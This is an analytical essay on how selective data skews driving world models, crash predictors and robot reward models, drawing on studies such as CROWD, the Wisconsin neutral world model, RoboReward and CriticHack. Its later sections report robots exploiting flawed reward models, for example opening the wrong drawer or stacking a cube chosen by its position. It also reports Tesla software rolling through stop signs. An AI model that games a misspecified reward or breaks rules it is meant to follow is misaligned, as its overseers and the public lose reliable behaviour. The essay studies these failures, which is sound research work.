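Many people who share dashcam footage save clips after something remarkable has happened, as players do on Medal. Universities and companies that record driving for research get the opposite skew, because their drivers rarely crash. An agent that learns about driving from video may therefore see far too many collisions or almost none.

Suppose that when a van edges out of a side road in front of a car, the two collide one time in 100. If a research log contains only the safe endings, a model trained on it will learn that the risk is zero. If people upload every collision but only one in 100 of the safe endings, about half of the uploaded clips will show a collision, and a model trained on them will learn that the risk is about 50%. A car using the first model might drive straight on, while a car using the second might brake hard for every van. A passenger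 would think the first car reckless and the second timid, though both could have the same goal and differ only in their predictions about the van.

### What drivers upload

In *CROWD*, Alam, Bazilinska and Bazilinskyy (2026) note that widely circulated dashcam clips show a disproportionate number of collisions, near misses and confrontations, and tend to be short and edited. Some people share them for practical reasons, such as asking for help or supporting a report to the police.

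The researchers wanted ordinary driving, so they looked instead for the long, unbroken drives that some YouTube channels publish. These often last more than 40 minutes, and people watch them to relax or leave them on in the background. The team searched for phrases such as "dashcam driving in" followed by the name of a city, watched the results and marked the stretches to keep. Each upload had to be at least five minutes long. The team cut out collisions and their aftermath, near misses, confrontations, police stops and parades, along with edited or speeded-up footage, motorways, rural roads and long waits in car parks. A program also proposed stretches from channels that specialise in long drives, and a person checked each one.

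By November 2026, CROWD contained 107,407 segments from 82,484 uploads, totalling 36,204 hours from 238 countries and territories. Half of the segments last longer than 14.5 minutes, while nuScenes, a standard research dataset recorded in Boston and Singapore, consists of 20-second scenes. CROWD includes links, timestamps and automatically detected objects, but no record of how the driver steered or braked, so anyone using it for behaviour cloning would first have to infer the actions.

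CROWD is still a sample of what people choose to publish, as Alam and colleagues acknowledge. They did not record how many videos they rejected during the manual search, so the selection function is unknown. Of the footage, 29% comes from the United States and 69% comes from just 1% of the places, while 86% of the uploads contain only daytime driving. People who film a drive for others to relax to may also drive more smoothly than usual, though that is a guess.

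The filter also pushes the data in the opposite direction. The team removed near misses as well as collisions, which discarded the moments that show how danger develops. That suits the studies of everyday traffic the researchers had in mind, but a world model trained only on CROWD would have little evidence that a drive can go wrong.

Recording all driving would avoid both problems, and a few studies have come close. The 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study fitted cameras to cars around Washington, DC, and recorded about 47,000 hours of driving, including crashes. Such studies are expensive, and privacy rules often restrict access to their data. According to Alam and colleagues, the public release of the 100-Car data covers only a subset of events, so outsiders still get a selected sample.

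Zhai, Abdel-Aty and colleagues (2025), in *SAVeD*, deliberately collected videos of incidents because research datasets rarely show how cars with driver-assistance systems fail. Their program searched more than 300,000 videos on sites such as YouTube, BiliBili and Douyin, using phrases like "self-driving vehicle near miss", and people reviewed the results. They kept 2,119 videos: 1,040 collisions, 602 near misses and 477 cases in which a person took over after the system made an error. The videos can show what a system did in the seconds before a crash, but not how often such systems crash. Official records are also incomplete. Zhai and colleagues note that more than two-thirds of minor crashes go unreported.

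### When poor video gives the answer away

Researchers use crash clips to train systems that warn of an accident before it happens. These systems also need clips of safe driving, and choosing them carelessly can make the test unreliable. Vipulananthan and Chitraranjan (2026) point out in *VAGNet* that the accident clips in the widely used Car Crash Dataset are mostly poor-quality YouTube videos, while its safe clips are high-quality footage from the BDD100K research collection. Many models have scored over 99% on this dataset in average precision, a measure of how consistently a model ranks crash clips above safe ones. Vipulananthan and Chitraranjan think these scores probably reflect the difference in video quality rather than an ability to foresee accidents.

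A model could get such a score by detecting blur or heavy compression, without using any information about the traffic. That would be useless in a car, where every frame comes from the same camera. This problem affects perception, but not what a driving agent would aim for. The explanation is also inferred from how the dataset was put together. Degrading the clean clips until they looked like the crash clips, then measuring how far the scores fell, would test it directly.

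Vipulananthan and Chitraranjan left the Car Crash Dataset out of their evaluation. Two of the datasets they used, DoTA and DADA, contain only accident videos, so the researchers cut safe clips from the uneventful driving before each accident. This gave the safe and dangerous clips the same picture quality. They also put all the clips from any one video in either the training set or the test set, so that a model couldn't score well by recognising a video from its training data. But they could extract only 745 suitable safe clips from DoTA, and all of them came from drives that ended in an accident.

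The dashcam company Nexar avoided the mismatch by using its own cameras for both kinds of clip. As Moura, Zhu and Zvitia (2025) explain in *Nexar Dashcam Collision Prediction Dataset and Challenge*, hard braking or sudden acceleration triggered the recordings. Annotators sorted hundreds of thousands of them into collisions, near collisions and normal driving. After further filtering, the company randomly drew 400 collisions, 350 near collisions and 750 normal clips, most of them about 40 seconds long.

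The normal clips make a demanding comparison because those cars also braked or accelerated sharply, but this means they don't show typical driving. A driver who notices a queue forming and slows down gently never triggers the camera, so the dataset leaves out much of the ordinary competent driving that prevents collisions. The company also kept only incidents with cars or trucks in which the impact was, or would have been, at the front of the recording car. A model trained on the dataset therefore gets no examples of collisions with pedestrians or cyclists.

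Splitting the clips evenly also makes danger look far more common than it is. Suppose a warning system catches 90% of dangerous clips and raises a false alarm on 5% of normal ones. On a balanced set like Nexar's, about 95% of its warnings would be correct. If only one clip in 1,000 were dangerous, fewer than 2% of its warnings would be correct. A car that acted on every warning would then brake unnecessarily more than 50 times for each danger it caught. Balanced data is fine for comparing models, as Moura and colleagues intended, but engineers would have to adjust for the true frequency of danger before letting such a system control the brakes.

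### World models that expect a safe ending

Research logs contain few collisions because collisions are rare, staging them is dangerous, and the drivers of the recording cars usually prevent them. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), from a team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, argues that the problem is worse than a shortage. The dangerous moments that logs do contain almost always end safely, so a world model trained on them learns to expect safe outcomes.

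The team tested two existing world models, Vista and GEM, on 100 dashcam recordings in which the car with the camera crashed. Each model received a single frame and the path the car actually took, but no information about how other road users would move. It then generated a 25-frame video of what would happen next. People who didn't know which model had made each video judged whether it showed a collision.

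Even when generation began half a second before impact, Vista generated a collision in only 9% of cases and GEM in 12%. In one recording, the car collided with a van crossing in front of it. Vista made the van vanish, and GEM made the car stop even though the path it had been given continued. In another, the car rear-ended the one ahead. Vista kept the gap between them constant, and GEM made the car in front speed away.

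The team then built what it calls a neutral world model and trained it on both kinds of footage. It used 7,700 clips from nuScenes and 7,939 from MM-AU, a collection of accident videos filmed from inside cars. Of the MM-AU clips, 6,194 showed a crash and 1,745 showed uneventful driving beforehand. Only 12.6% of the combined clips showed a turn, so the team repeated each of those five times, which raised the share of turns to 42% and lowered the share of straight driving from 55% to 37%. After this, the two sources supplied almost equal numbers of examples, and crashes made up 41% of the total. The team also gave extra weight in training to the parts of the picture that contained other road users, because a pedestrian who will soon be important may occupy very few pixels.

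| Test | Vista | GEM | Neutral world model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Generates the collision, starting 0.5 seconds before impact | 9% | 12% | 86% |
| Generates a false collision in uneventful MM-AU clips | 2% | 2% | 8% |
| Generates a false collision in nuScenes clips | 1% or less | 1% or less | 1% or less |

The table compares different models rather than the same model trained on different data. The neutral model had trained on thousands of MM-AU clips, and the test recordings came from other videos in the same collection. Vista and GEM may have done badly partly because the footage was unfamiliar. In their most common failure, the car left its assigned path. That could mean the models were biased toward safe endings, or only that they followed paths poorly in unfamiliar video. Another failure category included videos that froze or became incoherent. Training a second copy of the neutral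 model without the crash clips would show how much of the improvement came from those clips.

The path may also have revealed the answer. It came from the real recording, so in the half-second test much of it showed the car's movement after the impact. A model trained on thousands of crashes could have learned that a car that stops abruptly has probably hit something. However, the team smoothed the paths, which would have made abrupt stops less distinct.

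The model trained on 41% crashes generated false collisions in four of 50 uneventful MM-AU clips (8%), compared with one in 50 (2%) for the others. With so few clips, this is weak evidence that the excess of crashes made the model predict too many collisions. The excess probably does little harm to predictions made half a second before impact, because by then the image and the path almost determine the outcome. It could matter more two seconds before, when the same scene might still end either way. The false-collision tests used uneventful driving, so they don't measure how often the model generates a crash when the real outcome was a near miss.

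### The same reward, different choices

The team also used the models to choose between actions, and these tests are the most relevant to goals. For each possible path, a world model generated a video of the future. A reward function scored the video for safety, progress and comfort, with a heavy penalty for collisions, and a program chose the path with the higher score. The reward function was the same for Vista and the neutral model, so any difference in the chosen paths came from the models' predictions.

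One test used 200 scenes from NAVSIM, a driving benchmark. In each scene, two driving policies had proposed different paths, and only one path succeeded. On a scale from 0 to 1, the paths chosen with Vista's predictions scored 0.637 on average, and the paths chosen with the neutral model's predictions scored 0.783. Always choosing the better path would have scored 0.959.

For the other test, a person drove a van towards a pedestrian dummy on a cart that a colleague pulled across the road. The team repeated this six times, in dry and snowy conditions, sometimes with the dummy emerging from behind a parked vehicle. At ten recorded moments in each trial, the team used each model's predictions to choose between driving on and braking, and counted the driver's own action as correct. The models never controlled the van. Once the dummy had begun to cross, the neutral model's predictions always led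 to braking, while Vista's did so only 30% of the time. Before the dummy moved, Vista's predictions always led to driving on, which was correct. The neutral model's predictions led to braking too early in three of 30 cases, each time at the last moment before the crossing began.

Both systems' rewards penalised collisions equally heavily, but someone who saw only these choices might conclude that the system using Vista didn't care about hitting pedestrians. In Vista's videos, the dummy often stayed at the same distance while the van drove towards it, so driving on wrongly appeared safe. The van never hit the dummy, so a telltale stop after an impact can't explain the result. The earlier doubt about unfamiliar footage is also weaker here, because neither model had trained on recordings from the van.

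This is good evidence that optimism in a world model, a problem that also affects robots, can lead to bad decisions even when the goal is sound. It is weaker evidence that a lack of crashes in the training data caused the optimism, because Vista and the neutral model differ in design as well as data. The method is also not ready for use in a car, because the neutral model needs about 23 seconds to generate one short video and can't anticipate anything outside the view of a single front camera.

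### What driving models take from YouTube

In *Learning to Drive is a Free Gift*, Strong, Chang and colleagues (2026) trained a model called LFG on about 2 million samples from OpenDV, a collection of YouTube driving videos, before teaching it to drive. The Wisconsin team lists OpenDV among the datasets that contain almost no collisions, so footage from a video site isn't necessarily skewed the way viral dashcam clips are.

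Existing networks, rather than people, produced the labels that LFG learned to predict. One estimated the three-dimensional shape of the scene and the movement of the camera, another marked roads, vehicles and people, and others tracked which objects were moving. These teacher networks processed a whole short sequence of frames, while LFG received only the first part and had to predict the shape, contents and movement of the rest.

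The researchers then froze LFG and trained a small planner on top of it, using labelled driving data from NAVSIM. The planner learned which path to take from that data. The YouTube videos had mainly taught LFG to judge the layout of a scene and anticipate how it would change over the next few frames.

The benefit was greatest when labelled data was scarce. With 10% of the labels, the planner based on LFG scored 81.4 out of 100 on NAVSIM, matching a planner that used all the labels and was based on DINOv3, a general image model. Doubling the amount of YouTube video raised LFG's score from 66.3 to 76.6 with only 1% of the labels, but with all the labels the score fell slightly, from 85.2 to 84.8. This pattern is consistent with video giving the model a head start in perception, much of which it could eventually learn from labelled driving. With all the labels, a rival system with three cameras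 and a laser scanner still did better, at 88.1.

Video also contains some information about drivers' choices. LFG learns to predict where the camera will go next, which depends on how the driver steers. A model that predicts the car will slow for a junction, or creep past a stop sign, has learned something about drivers' habits. Those predictions cover only a few frames, and the planner can override them, so any effect on the car's goals is likely to be small. Strong and colleagues did not test for such an effect.

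Earlier methods relied on drivers' behaviour to different degrees. PPGeo learned depth and the car's own motion by checking that successive frames were consistent. In 2022, ACO used drivers' actions in its pretraining, and SelfD set out to learn driving policies from the web. Selective uploading could affect an agent's choices more directly in methods like ACO and SelfD, because what drivers did is part of what the model learns.

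### Ordinary driving can be illegal

Removing crashes and stunts from a dataset leaves ordinary driving, which is not always lawful. Many drivers slow to walking pace at a stop sign, look around and carry on if the way is clear. Tesla's cars have done this too, but the company's records and public statements suggest at least two causes.

The first was deliberate. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla submitted to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, describes a "rolling stop" function that the company added to a test version of its Full Self-Driving software in October 2020. It let a car pass through an all-way stop, a junction where every driver must stop, at up to 5.6 miles per hour. This happened only if the driver had switched the function on, the car was already below that speed, visibility was good, every road into the junction had a limit of 30 miles per hour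 or less, and the software detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Otherwise the car came to a complete stop.

Tesla met the regulator twice in January 2022, then recalled 53,822 vehicles and disabled the rolling-stop function with a software update. It knew of no collisions or injuries caused by the function. The engineers who wrote the conditions for rolling through a stop may well have had human drivers in mind. But the car did not infer from recordings that people dislike stopping, so the recall shows what Tesla intended and provides no evidence about what an agent learned.

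Disabling the function didn't end the problem. A year later, Tesla recalled 362,758 vehicles, and Fortune (2023) reported that the regulator's examples of unsafe behaviour at junctions again included failing to stop completely. Imitation isn't the obvious explanation for this either, because Tesla had not yet released the version of its software that learned to drive mainly by copying people.

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, demonstrated FSD V12 in August 2023 with Ashok Elluswamy, who led the software team. Kothari (2023), in *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk’s FSD V12 Test Drive*, reports Musk's claim that the previous version had over 300,000 lines of hand-written code and that the new one had no line telling it to stop at a stop sign. It had learned from videos that Tesla's cars recorded. At one junction the car slowed for a stop sign, drove over the painted line and continued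 without stopping.

According to Kothari, Elluswamy gave a figure that would explain this, saying that only 0.5% of people actually stop at stop signs. In Notebookcheck's *Elon Musk takes FSD Beta V12 on 45-minute rush hour demo*, Musk first puts the figure at 5%, and his companion corrects him, saying that 0.5% of drivers come to a complete halt at all stop signs. These claims differ, because a driver who usually stops but sometimes rolls through would count as stopping in Kothari's version but not in Notebookcheck's. Tesla's analysis may also have covered only its own customers. But if the true figure is anywhere near this low, even a car that copied a representative sample of drivers would hardly ever make a legal stop.

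Musk also said that Tesla had specially trained the system to obey stop signs because regulators insisted. Some people have taken this to mean that the company had to hunt for footage of full stops. Kothari's account doesn't describe the method, but such a search is plausible. If 0.5% of stops are complete, Tesla would have to watch 200 stops on average to find one. To make complete stops half of the training examples, it would have to select them at 199 times the rate of rolling ones. That selection function would badly misrepresent how people drive, but Tesla would be using it deliberately, to teach the car to stop fully.

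It's unclear why the car still rolled through the sign. The special training may have been incomplete, or the habit of rolling may have persisted through it, as the first targets did for Brown and Young's maze agents. The car might also have misestimated its speed or failed to detect the line. A single stop sign in a pixelated live stream isn't enough evidence to tell a learned preference from an error in perception or control.

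### Which human drivers to copy

Tesla aimed to copy good drivers rather than average ones. *Cars that learn from humans*, a forum post that reproduces a passage from Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, quotes the engineer Dhaval Shroff: "we only use data from humans when they handled a situation well." Staff graded the recordings, and Musk told them to look for what "a five-star Uber driver would do". By early 2023 the project had analysed 10 million frames, though Teslarati gives the figure as 10 million clips.

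Selecting drives by quality, using passenger ratings or graded recordings, should remove many clumsy or dangerous manoeuvres, but it might do little about rolling stops. Passengers give five stars for a smooth, prompt and friendly ride, and few are likely to deduct one because the car crossed the stop line at two miles per hour. Someone grading a recording could easily make the same judgement.

Instructions to staff may have pushed the data further from the law. InsideEVs' *Tesla Autopilot Trainers Were Told To Ignore ‘No Turn On Red’ Signs* summarises a Business Insider investigation based on interviews with 17 current and former employees who labelled video. Jalopnik's *Tesla Workers Trained Autopilot To Ignore Road Signs* quotes a passage in which some of these workers said managers had told them to ignore signs prohibiting turns on red or U-turns, so that they would not train the system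 to obey them. The reported aim was a car that drove like a human rather than a robot following rules. If the workers' accounts are right, someone at Tesla decided what counts as good driving before any model was trained on the data.

Even a huge fleet supplies a heavily selected sample. Teslarati reports that Musk has said only about one mile in 10,000 is useful for training. The rest are presumably uneventful, and a company that discards them may discard the rare recordings of drivers who stop properly at an empty junction.

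A rolling stop counts as ordinary competent behaviour. A car that copies it has learned a real preference among drivers for saving a few seconds when the way looks clear. Whether that goal is misspecified depends on whose intention counts. Rolling stops matched Tesla's intention in 2020, when the company wrote them into its software, but conflicted with the regulator's.

Rolling stops are therefore the driving case closest to a learned fault in an agent's goals, but selective publication didn't cause the fault. The recordings came from customers' cars, and a more representative sample would probably have made it worse. No public study of Tesla's system tests whether a car that can stop fully and recognises the stop sign still rolls through when told to obey the law. In 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the software breaks traffic law when responding to signals, signs and lane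 markings. Its request to Tesla covers every version of Full Self-Driving, so the answers could concern both behaviour that engineers wrote and behaviour that the car copied.

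## Robot reward models trained on successes

Like Tesla, whose graders picked out good driving for a car to copy, robotics laboratories keep their good recordings. Some now use them to train reward models that score a video of a robot against an instruction such as "open the middle drawer". Further training adjusts the robot's behaviour to raise that score. The score is the objective, so an error in it makes the goal wrong even if the robot moves skilfully and correctly predicts the effects of its movements.

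### Why robot datasets contain few failures

Robots act in real time on real hardware, so every trial takes staff time, and a failed one can break the robot or something near it. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) add in *Position* that the failures that do happen rarely reach public datasets, because laboratories filter them out or withhold them.

Laboratories that train robots by imitation have a reason to leave out failures, because a robot that cloned a recording of a dropped cup would learn to drop cups. Behaviour cloning teaches a robot what an expert did but, as Kondoh, Ota and colleagues (2026) point out in *CounterAlign*, not which other actions would have been wrong. Open X-Embodiment, a pooled collection of about a million demonstrations from 22 kinds of robot, consists mostly of successes. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) drew on this collection and gave every original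 episode the highest possible score.

This is outcome selection, but it happens mainly in laboratories and has little to do with what people like to publish online. It may even help a robot that only copies, as Russo's result suggests. A reward model has a different job. It has to tell good attempts from bad ones, and success-only data contains no bad ones to compare. (World models trained on such data can have a related problem, predicting success for actions that fail.)

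### Progress measured by the clock

Few robot videos come with frame-by-frame scores, so researchers often derive them from the clock. If a successful demonstration has T frames, frame t gets the label t/T, and frame 30 of 100 counts as 30% complete. ReWiND, a reward model that Tian and colleagues tested, learns by minimising the sum of this quantity over all frames:

(r_t − t/T)² + (r_t⁻)²

Here r_t is the model's score for a frame of the real video, and r_t⁻, which should be zero, is its score for a frame of an artificially spoiled copy.

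A model trained to minimise squared error tends to give frames that look alike their average label. Suppose a robot has to put a mug on a shelf, and in every demonstration the mug is just above the shelf 90% of the way through. The model will learn to score that view at about 0.9. In use, the robot might drop the mug from there four times in ten, but the demonstrations contain no drops. After a drop, the score might even keep rising as the arm moves away, because in every demonstration the arm moved away last.

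Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, found that a common test of reward models has the same weakness. The test checks whether later frames of a successful video get higher scores. A program that used only the elapsed time got a perfect correlation of 1.000, higher than any real reward model they tried. The smaller version of Lee and colleagues' RoboReward got 0.807, one of the best results among models built for robots, but it was the worst of those models at detecting when a robot lost progress.

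Altering successful videos to create examples of failure helps a reward model only if the results resemble real failures. ReWiND plays some videos backwards and trains its reward model to score them lower. But a cup slipping out of a gripper looks little like a reversed video of someone picking it up.

### Comparing reward models with people

Tian and colleagues compared three reward models with human judgements from RoboArena, a project in which evaluators choose a task, run several unidentified robot policies on it and score each attempt from 0 to 100. The comparison covered 723 tasks with two to six attempts each. For each pair of attempts with different human scores, the researchers checked whether the reward model ranked the two in the same order, which random guessing would do half the time.

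One of the models, ReWiND, was trained on demonstrations from Open X-Embodiment. Another, Dopamine, was a vision-language model, which processes both pictures and text, further trained on automatically generated progress labels. The last, GVL, used no extra training. It gave shuffled video frames to a general model, in this case GPT-5, and asked it to score each one.

The models ordered 72% to 77% of pairs correctly when robots picked up and placed objects. Their accuracy fell to the low or mid 60s when robots turned an object or poured something, and to 52% to 62% when robots used a tool, such as a whiteboard eraser. The figures for difficult tasks are less certain because only 47 tasks involved tools and 30 involved pouring, compared with 427 that involved picking and placing.

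Individual videos provide evidence that the models scored poor attempts too high. The ranking figures alone don't, because a model can also put a pair in the wrong order by scoring the better attempt too low. In one video, recorded on the researchers' own robot, the instruction was to lift a lid with two hands and set it down without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models still gave high scores. In a RoboArena video, a robot spilled nuts outside a plate while pouring them, and the scores from GVL and ReWiND kept rising.

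The comparison can't isolate the effect of training on robots' successes. GVL's accuracy also fell on harder tasks, even though GPT-5 had no special training on robot demonstrations for this test. Mistakes in those tasks may be harder to see, since a few spilled nuts take up little of a picture.

The researchers then added examples of bad behaviour to GVL's prompt. Written descriptions of common failures made almost no difference. Adding pictures of these failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, where failures tend to be obvious, such as grabbing the wrong object. Improving accuracy on pouring and tool use also required adding frame-by-frame scores for a bad attempt, which raised it by about 10%. To produce these scores, the researchers ran GVL ten times on a pair of attempts and kept a set of scores that agreed with the human's preference.

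The failure descriptions came from evaluators' comments on the same tasks used in the test. The gains therefore show that GVL can use a relevant example when given one, but not how well it would do on a new task with no recorded failures.

### Failures already on the web

Tian and colleagues argue that although the training data of vision-language models includes web pictures and videos of accidents and unsafe behaviour, this material doesn't show which robot behaviours people would reject. The example prompts partly support this, since GPT-5 had presumably seen many spills but still did better after seeing a robot's failure with scores attached.

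Later tests suggest the objection is partly right. Liang and colleagues collected 1,117 videos of real robots running learned policies, in which failures had arisen naturally, and tested 27 reward models and general models. When attempts at a task differed in how much the robot completed, GPT-6.1 Sol, a general model, gave the most complete attempt the highest final score at least three-quarters of the time, compared with less than half the time for random choice. Only one of the models built for robots did as well.

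General models reported a loss of progress far more often than usual after a robot dropped something, but barely more often than usual after it put something in the wrong place. A drop looks like a setback in almost any video, whereas a cup put on the wrong shelf looks like success unless the viewer checks the instruction. Web videos rarely come with an instruction that the person in them disobeyed. Models built for robots detected wrong placements more often, though even the best caught no more than half. Models thus seem to learn about obvious accidents from the web, but much less about competent-looking behaviour that breaks an instruction.

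Tian and colleagues also answer three other objections. One is that reward models fail because their sensors don't capture force, touch and sound. They reply that people can judge the same behaviour without those signals. The survey by Liang and colleagues gives the objection some support, because hiding the most informative camera view made nearly every model less accurate, and extra cameras helped models designed to use them. But a missing view can't explain high scores for a spill that is clearly visible to the camera.

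Nobody can use successes alone to estimate how often a reward model gives false positives, because a false positive is a failure that the model scores as a success. Estimating that rate requires collecting failures, which is expensive, even if the model learns to estimate its own uncertainty.

The remaining suggestion is to replace learned scores with formal rules that a program can check, such as "the lid never touches the bowl". Such a rule protects only the objects its writer thought to mention. Tian and colleagues reply that these rules have been hard to write for every situation a robot might meet, though they could work alongside a learned reward.

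### Making failures out of successes

Lee and colleagues use hindsight relabelling in reverse, keeping the video of a success and changing the instruction so that the robot appears to have failed. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot on the stove becomes a failed attempt to clean the pot, or a partly successful attempt to put the pepper on a shelf.

The researchers first have a vision-language model describe the video, then have language models propose instructions under which the video would earn each score from 1 (no progress) to 4 (one minor requirement missed). The original instruction keeps its score of 5. Another check rejects instructions that don't fit the video or the score. The researchers also cut successful videos short, so that the robot seems to stop partway through the task. These examples and RoboArena's real attempts make up a training set of 45,072 examples.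 People checked a separate test set, and the 2,831 examples that remained form a benchmark.

Changing a demonstration's instruction doesn't create a mismatch if the robot's actions also satisfy the new instruction. For example, a robot that puts a cup on a tray on the table has also put it on the table. Kondoh and colleagues, who use a related method to train robot policies, therefore avoid instructions that are too similar, and they don't assume a pair is mismatched when they have changed both the instruction and the action.

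Lee and colleagues measured what the artificial failures contributed by training a small model on different mixtures of data. Errors are in points on the five-point scale, so lower is better:

| Training data | Average error on the whole benchmark | Average error on RoboArena videos |
|---|---:|---:|
| No additional training | 1.032 | 0.929 |
| RoboArena attempts and Open X-Embodiment successes | 1.450 | 0.797 |
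| The same, plus changed instructions | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| The same, plus changed instructions and shortened videos | 0.845 | 0.806 |

Training on RoboArena and unaltered successes made the model worse overall. This is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring the harm of success-heavy training. The model still improved on RoboArena, where its training data included real failures, so it apparently didn't apply what it learned there to other robots. It may have learned to give high scores to anything that looked like Open X-Embodiment footage, much as an accident detector might learn to recognise blurry video instead of accidents.

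The benchmark exaggerates the benefit of the artificial failures, though. Outside RoboArena, its failure examples were also made by changing instructions and shortening videos, so the best model was tested on the same kind of example it was trained on.

The full method also helped real robots. Lee and colleagues used the larger RoboReward model to train a robot arm on two tasks, then tested it 20 times on each. Success at moving a toy monkey onto a towel rose from 5% to 50%, and success at opening a drawer rose from 10% to 80%. When a person provided the rewards, success rates reached 75% and 90%. With rewards from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model designed for robotics, they reached only 10% and 45%. That model had given the highest score to an attempt that left the drawer closed.

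### Which real failures help

Real failures can be expensive to collect, so Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026), in *The Right Kind of Wrong*, compared four ways of producing failures. In the most expensive, an operator guided the robot's arm through a failure by hand, put the objects back, and replayed the movement on camera. The researchers also recorded the robot's own failed attempts, filmed people failing at the tasks with their hands, and scripted failures in a simulated copy of the scene. The human videos needed no robot, and the simulated failures cost almost nothing once the researchers had built the scene.

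They used each kind of failure to adapt a copy of Robometer, a widely used reward model, and then used each copy to train a robot to remove a lid, pour from a cup and stack cups. The robot ran a general policy called π0. The researchers left π0 frozen and trained only a small network that steers π0 by choosing the random noise from which it generates movements. The reward combined Robometer's estimate of progress with a person's judgement of whether the robot had succeeded.

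The robot's average success rate was 40% with the original Robometer and between 60% and 73.3% with the adapted versions, with the hand-guided failures giving the highest average. The ranking of the four sources is uncertain because each figure for a single task comes from only 20 trials, and a robot that really succeeded half the time could easily score from 30% to 70% in such a test.

Cup stacking accounts for much of the original model's poor average. The robot stacked the cups in 45% of trials before this training, but in only 5% after training with the original Robometer. On a sample video, the model estimated the task was about half complete before any cup had moved, apparently because some cups were already stacked. A robot that gets substantial credit for the cups' starting position can gain less by moving them, which may be why even the person's judgements of success didn't prevent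 the decline.

The frozen policy could still stack cups, so the robot had not lost the skill. But the researchers don't report what it did in the failed trials. It may have learned to seek the wrong outcome, or the poor reward may just have taught the steering network to choose bad noise. The drop from nine successes out of 20 to one is unlikely to be due to chance in the trials, although repeating the training might give a different result.

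The experiment also can't show that the added failures caused the improvement. The original Robometer had already trained on some failed attempts, so it was not a success-only model. Adapting it familiarised it with the particular robot, tasks and objects as well. Training a robot with a version adapted only to successes from the same tasks would have separated these effects, but the researchers didn't do this.

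Adding more failures did not always improve the reward model. Ten of the robot's own attempts per task worked about as well as five hand-guided recordings, but with 20 the model became worse than the original. Too many simulated failures were also harmful. Larger datasets got more training steps, so the excess training may have caused this. Adding examples to GVL's prompt made almost no difference, unlike in the study by Tian and colleagues. The two studies used different general models, and the examples here had one score per attempt instead of one per frame.

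Tests on recorded videos were a poor guide to which reward model would train the best robot. Across 15 combinations of reward and task, success after training correlated at 0.40 with how well the reward model ranked attempts and at 0.24 with how well it detected success. Neither correlation is clearly different from zero. Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between accuracy and later success, but they worked in simulation and compared versions of a model from different stages of training. Each real-robot result came from only 20 trials, which would make even a strong relationship look weaker.

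### Larger collections of failures

Recordings of robot failures are less scarce than they used to be. Liang and colleagues note that RoboMIND includes about 5,000 failures of human-operated robots, labelled by cause, and that Robometer's dataset contains failed and poor attempts among more than a million recordings. In *RoboFailAtlas*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 124,354 attempts at 85 simulated tasks, of which 85,969 failed.

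All the attempts came from one policy, π0.5, acting on its own in two simulators. The simulators recorded whether each attempt succeeded, so nobody had to infer this from the video. For 29,500 attempts, the researchers also labelled what went wrong, what remained undone and whether the robot recovered. Their 36 types of failure distinguish, for example, never grasping an object from losing its grip on it.

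Existing reward models did badly at recognising success in this collection. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, Robometer scored 0.75 and the larger RoboReward model 0.52, while a model trained on the new data scored 0.99. The gap exaggerates the value of training on failures, because the new model was trained and tested on the same tasks, simulator and policy.

Zhao and colleagues also used their models to train robots on five of the simulated tasks. The robots began with an average success rate of 38.0%, which rose to 40.8% when the reward was the simulator's record of success. A learned reward for progress and success gave 40.0%, even though its model recognised success almost perfectly. Adding penalties for particular kinds of failure raised the average to 50.6%, so the robots gained more from information about what had gone wrong than from the result alone.

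These collections don't replace the missing record of ordinary robot behaviour. RoboFailAtlas shows how one policy fails in simulation, and another robot may fail differently. Models that have learned from failures can also mistake progress for a setback. In tests by Liang and colleagues, the typical model built for robots reported a loss of progress at about a quarter of the moments when the robot was making progress.

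### A robot that opens the wrong drawer

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of a distorted goal. A simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. The researchers trained one copy of the robot with Robometer's scores and another, from the same starting point, with the simulator's record of whether it had completed the task. They counted how often each copy opened the upper drawer without completing the task.

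At the start, the robot opened the correct drawer in 17.2% of attempts and made the wrong-drawer error in 14.1%. Training with Robometer raised success by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer errors by 10.9. Training with the simulator's record raised success by 13.9 points and errors by only 1.6, a change too small to distinguish from zero. RoboReward had a similar effect to Robometer, increasing errors by 11.6 points.

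The scores explain why both outcomes became more common. Robometer gave successful attempts an average of 0.64, wrong-drawer attempts 0.61, and all attempts together 0.32. Most of the other failures had accomplished little and scored far lower. In theory, training of this kind changes the share of each sort of behaviour as follows:

new share ∝ old share × exp(k × score)

The number k is larger when training moves the robot further from its original behaviour. The exponential acts like the selection function in the speedrun example, except that it selects among the robot's own attempts. If every attempt had the average score for its outcome and k were 2, successes would rise from 17% to about 30%, and wrong-drawer errors from 14% to about 23%. Attempts that achieved little would become less common.

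An engineer could easily miss this because the robot's success rate improved and Robometer separated successes from failures well overall, scoring 0.850, where 0.5 is chance. But it scored only 0.539 at separating successes from wrong-drawer attempts. When the researchers changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one. It had learned to recognise a drawer opening, regardless of which drawer the instruction named.

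The problem carried over to a real robot. The original policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of 120 trials. Policies trained in simulation with Robometer did so 24.2% of the time, and those trained with the simulator's record did so 10.0% of the time.

In another task, the robot had to stack a bright red cube and ignore a similar one. Robometer training increased wrong stacks from 20% to 69% when the cubes were in one arrangement, and eliminated them when the cubes were swapped. Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube in one of the two positions, whichever cube that was, and the robot learned to pick the cube in that position. Agents in CoinRun similarly learned to head for a place instead of a coin.

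The stacking robot could have learned the right task. Luo and colleagues retrained it from the same starting point, but before Robometer scored an attempt, they returned any object that the instruction didn't mention to its original place in the simulated picture. The robot then stacked the correct cube in 82% of attempts and never stacked the wrong one. It needed only modest training to do the task well, so it passes Shah and colleagues' test of capability. The reward was at fault, although there is no way to check whether the robot mistook one cube for the other, because its policy makes no predictions.

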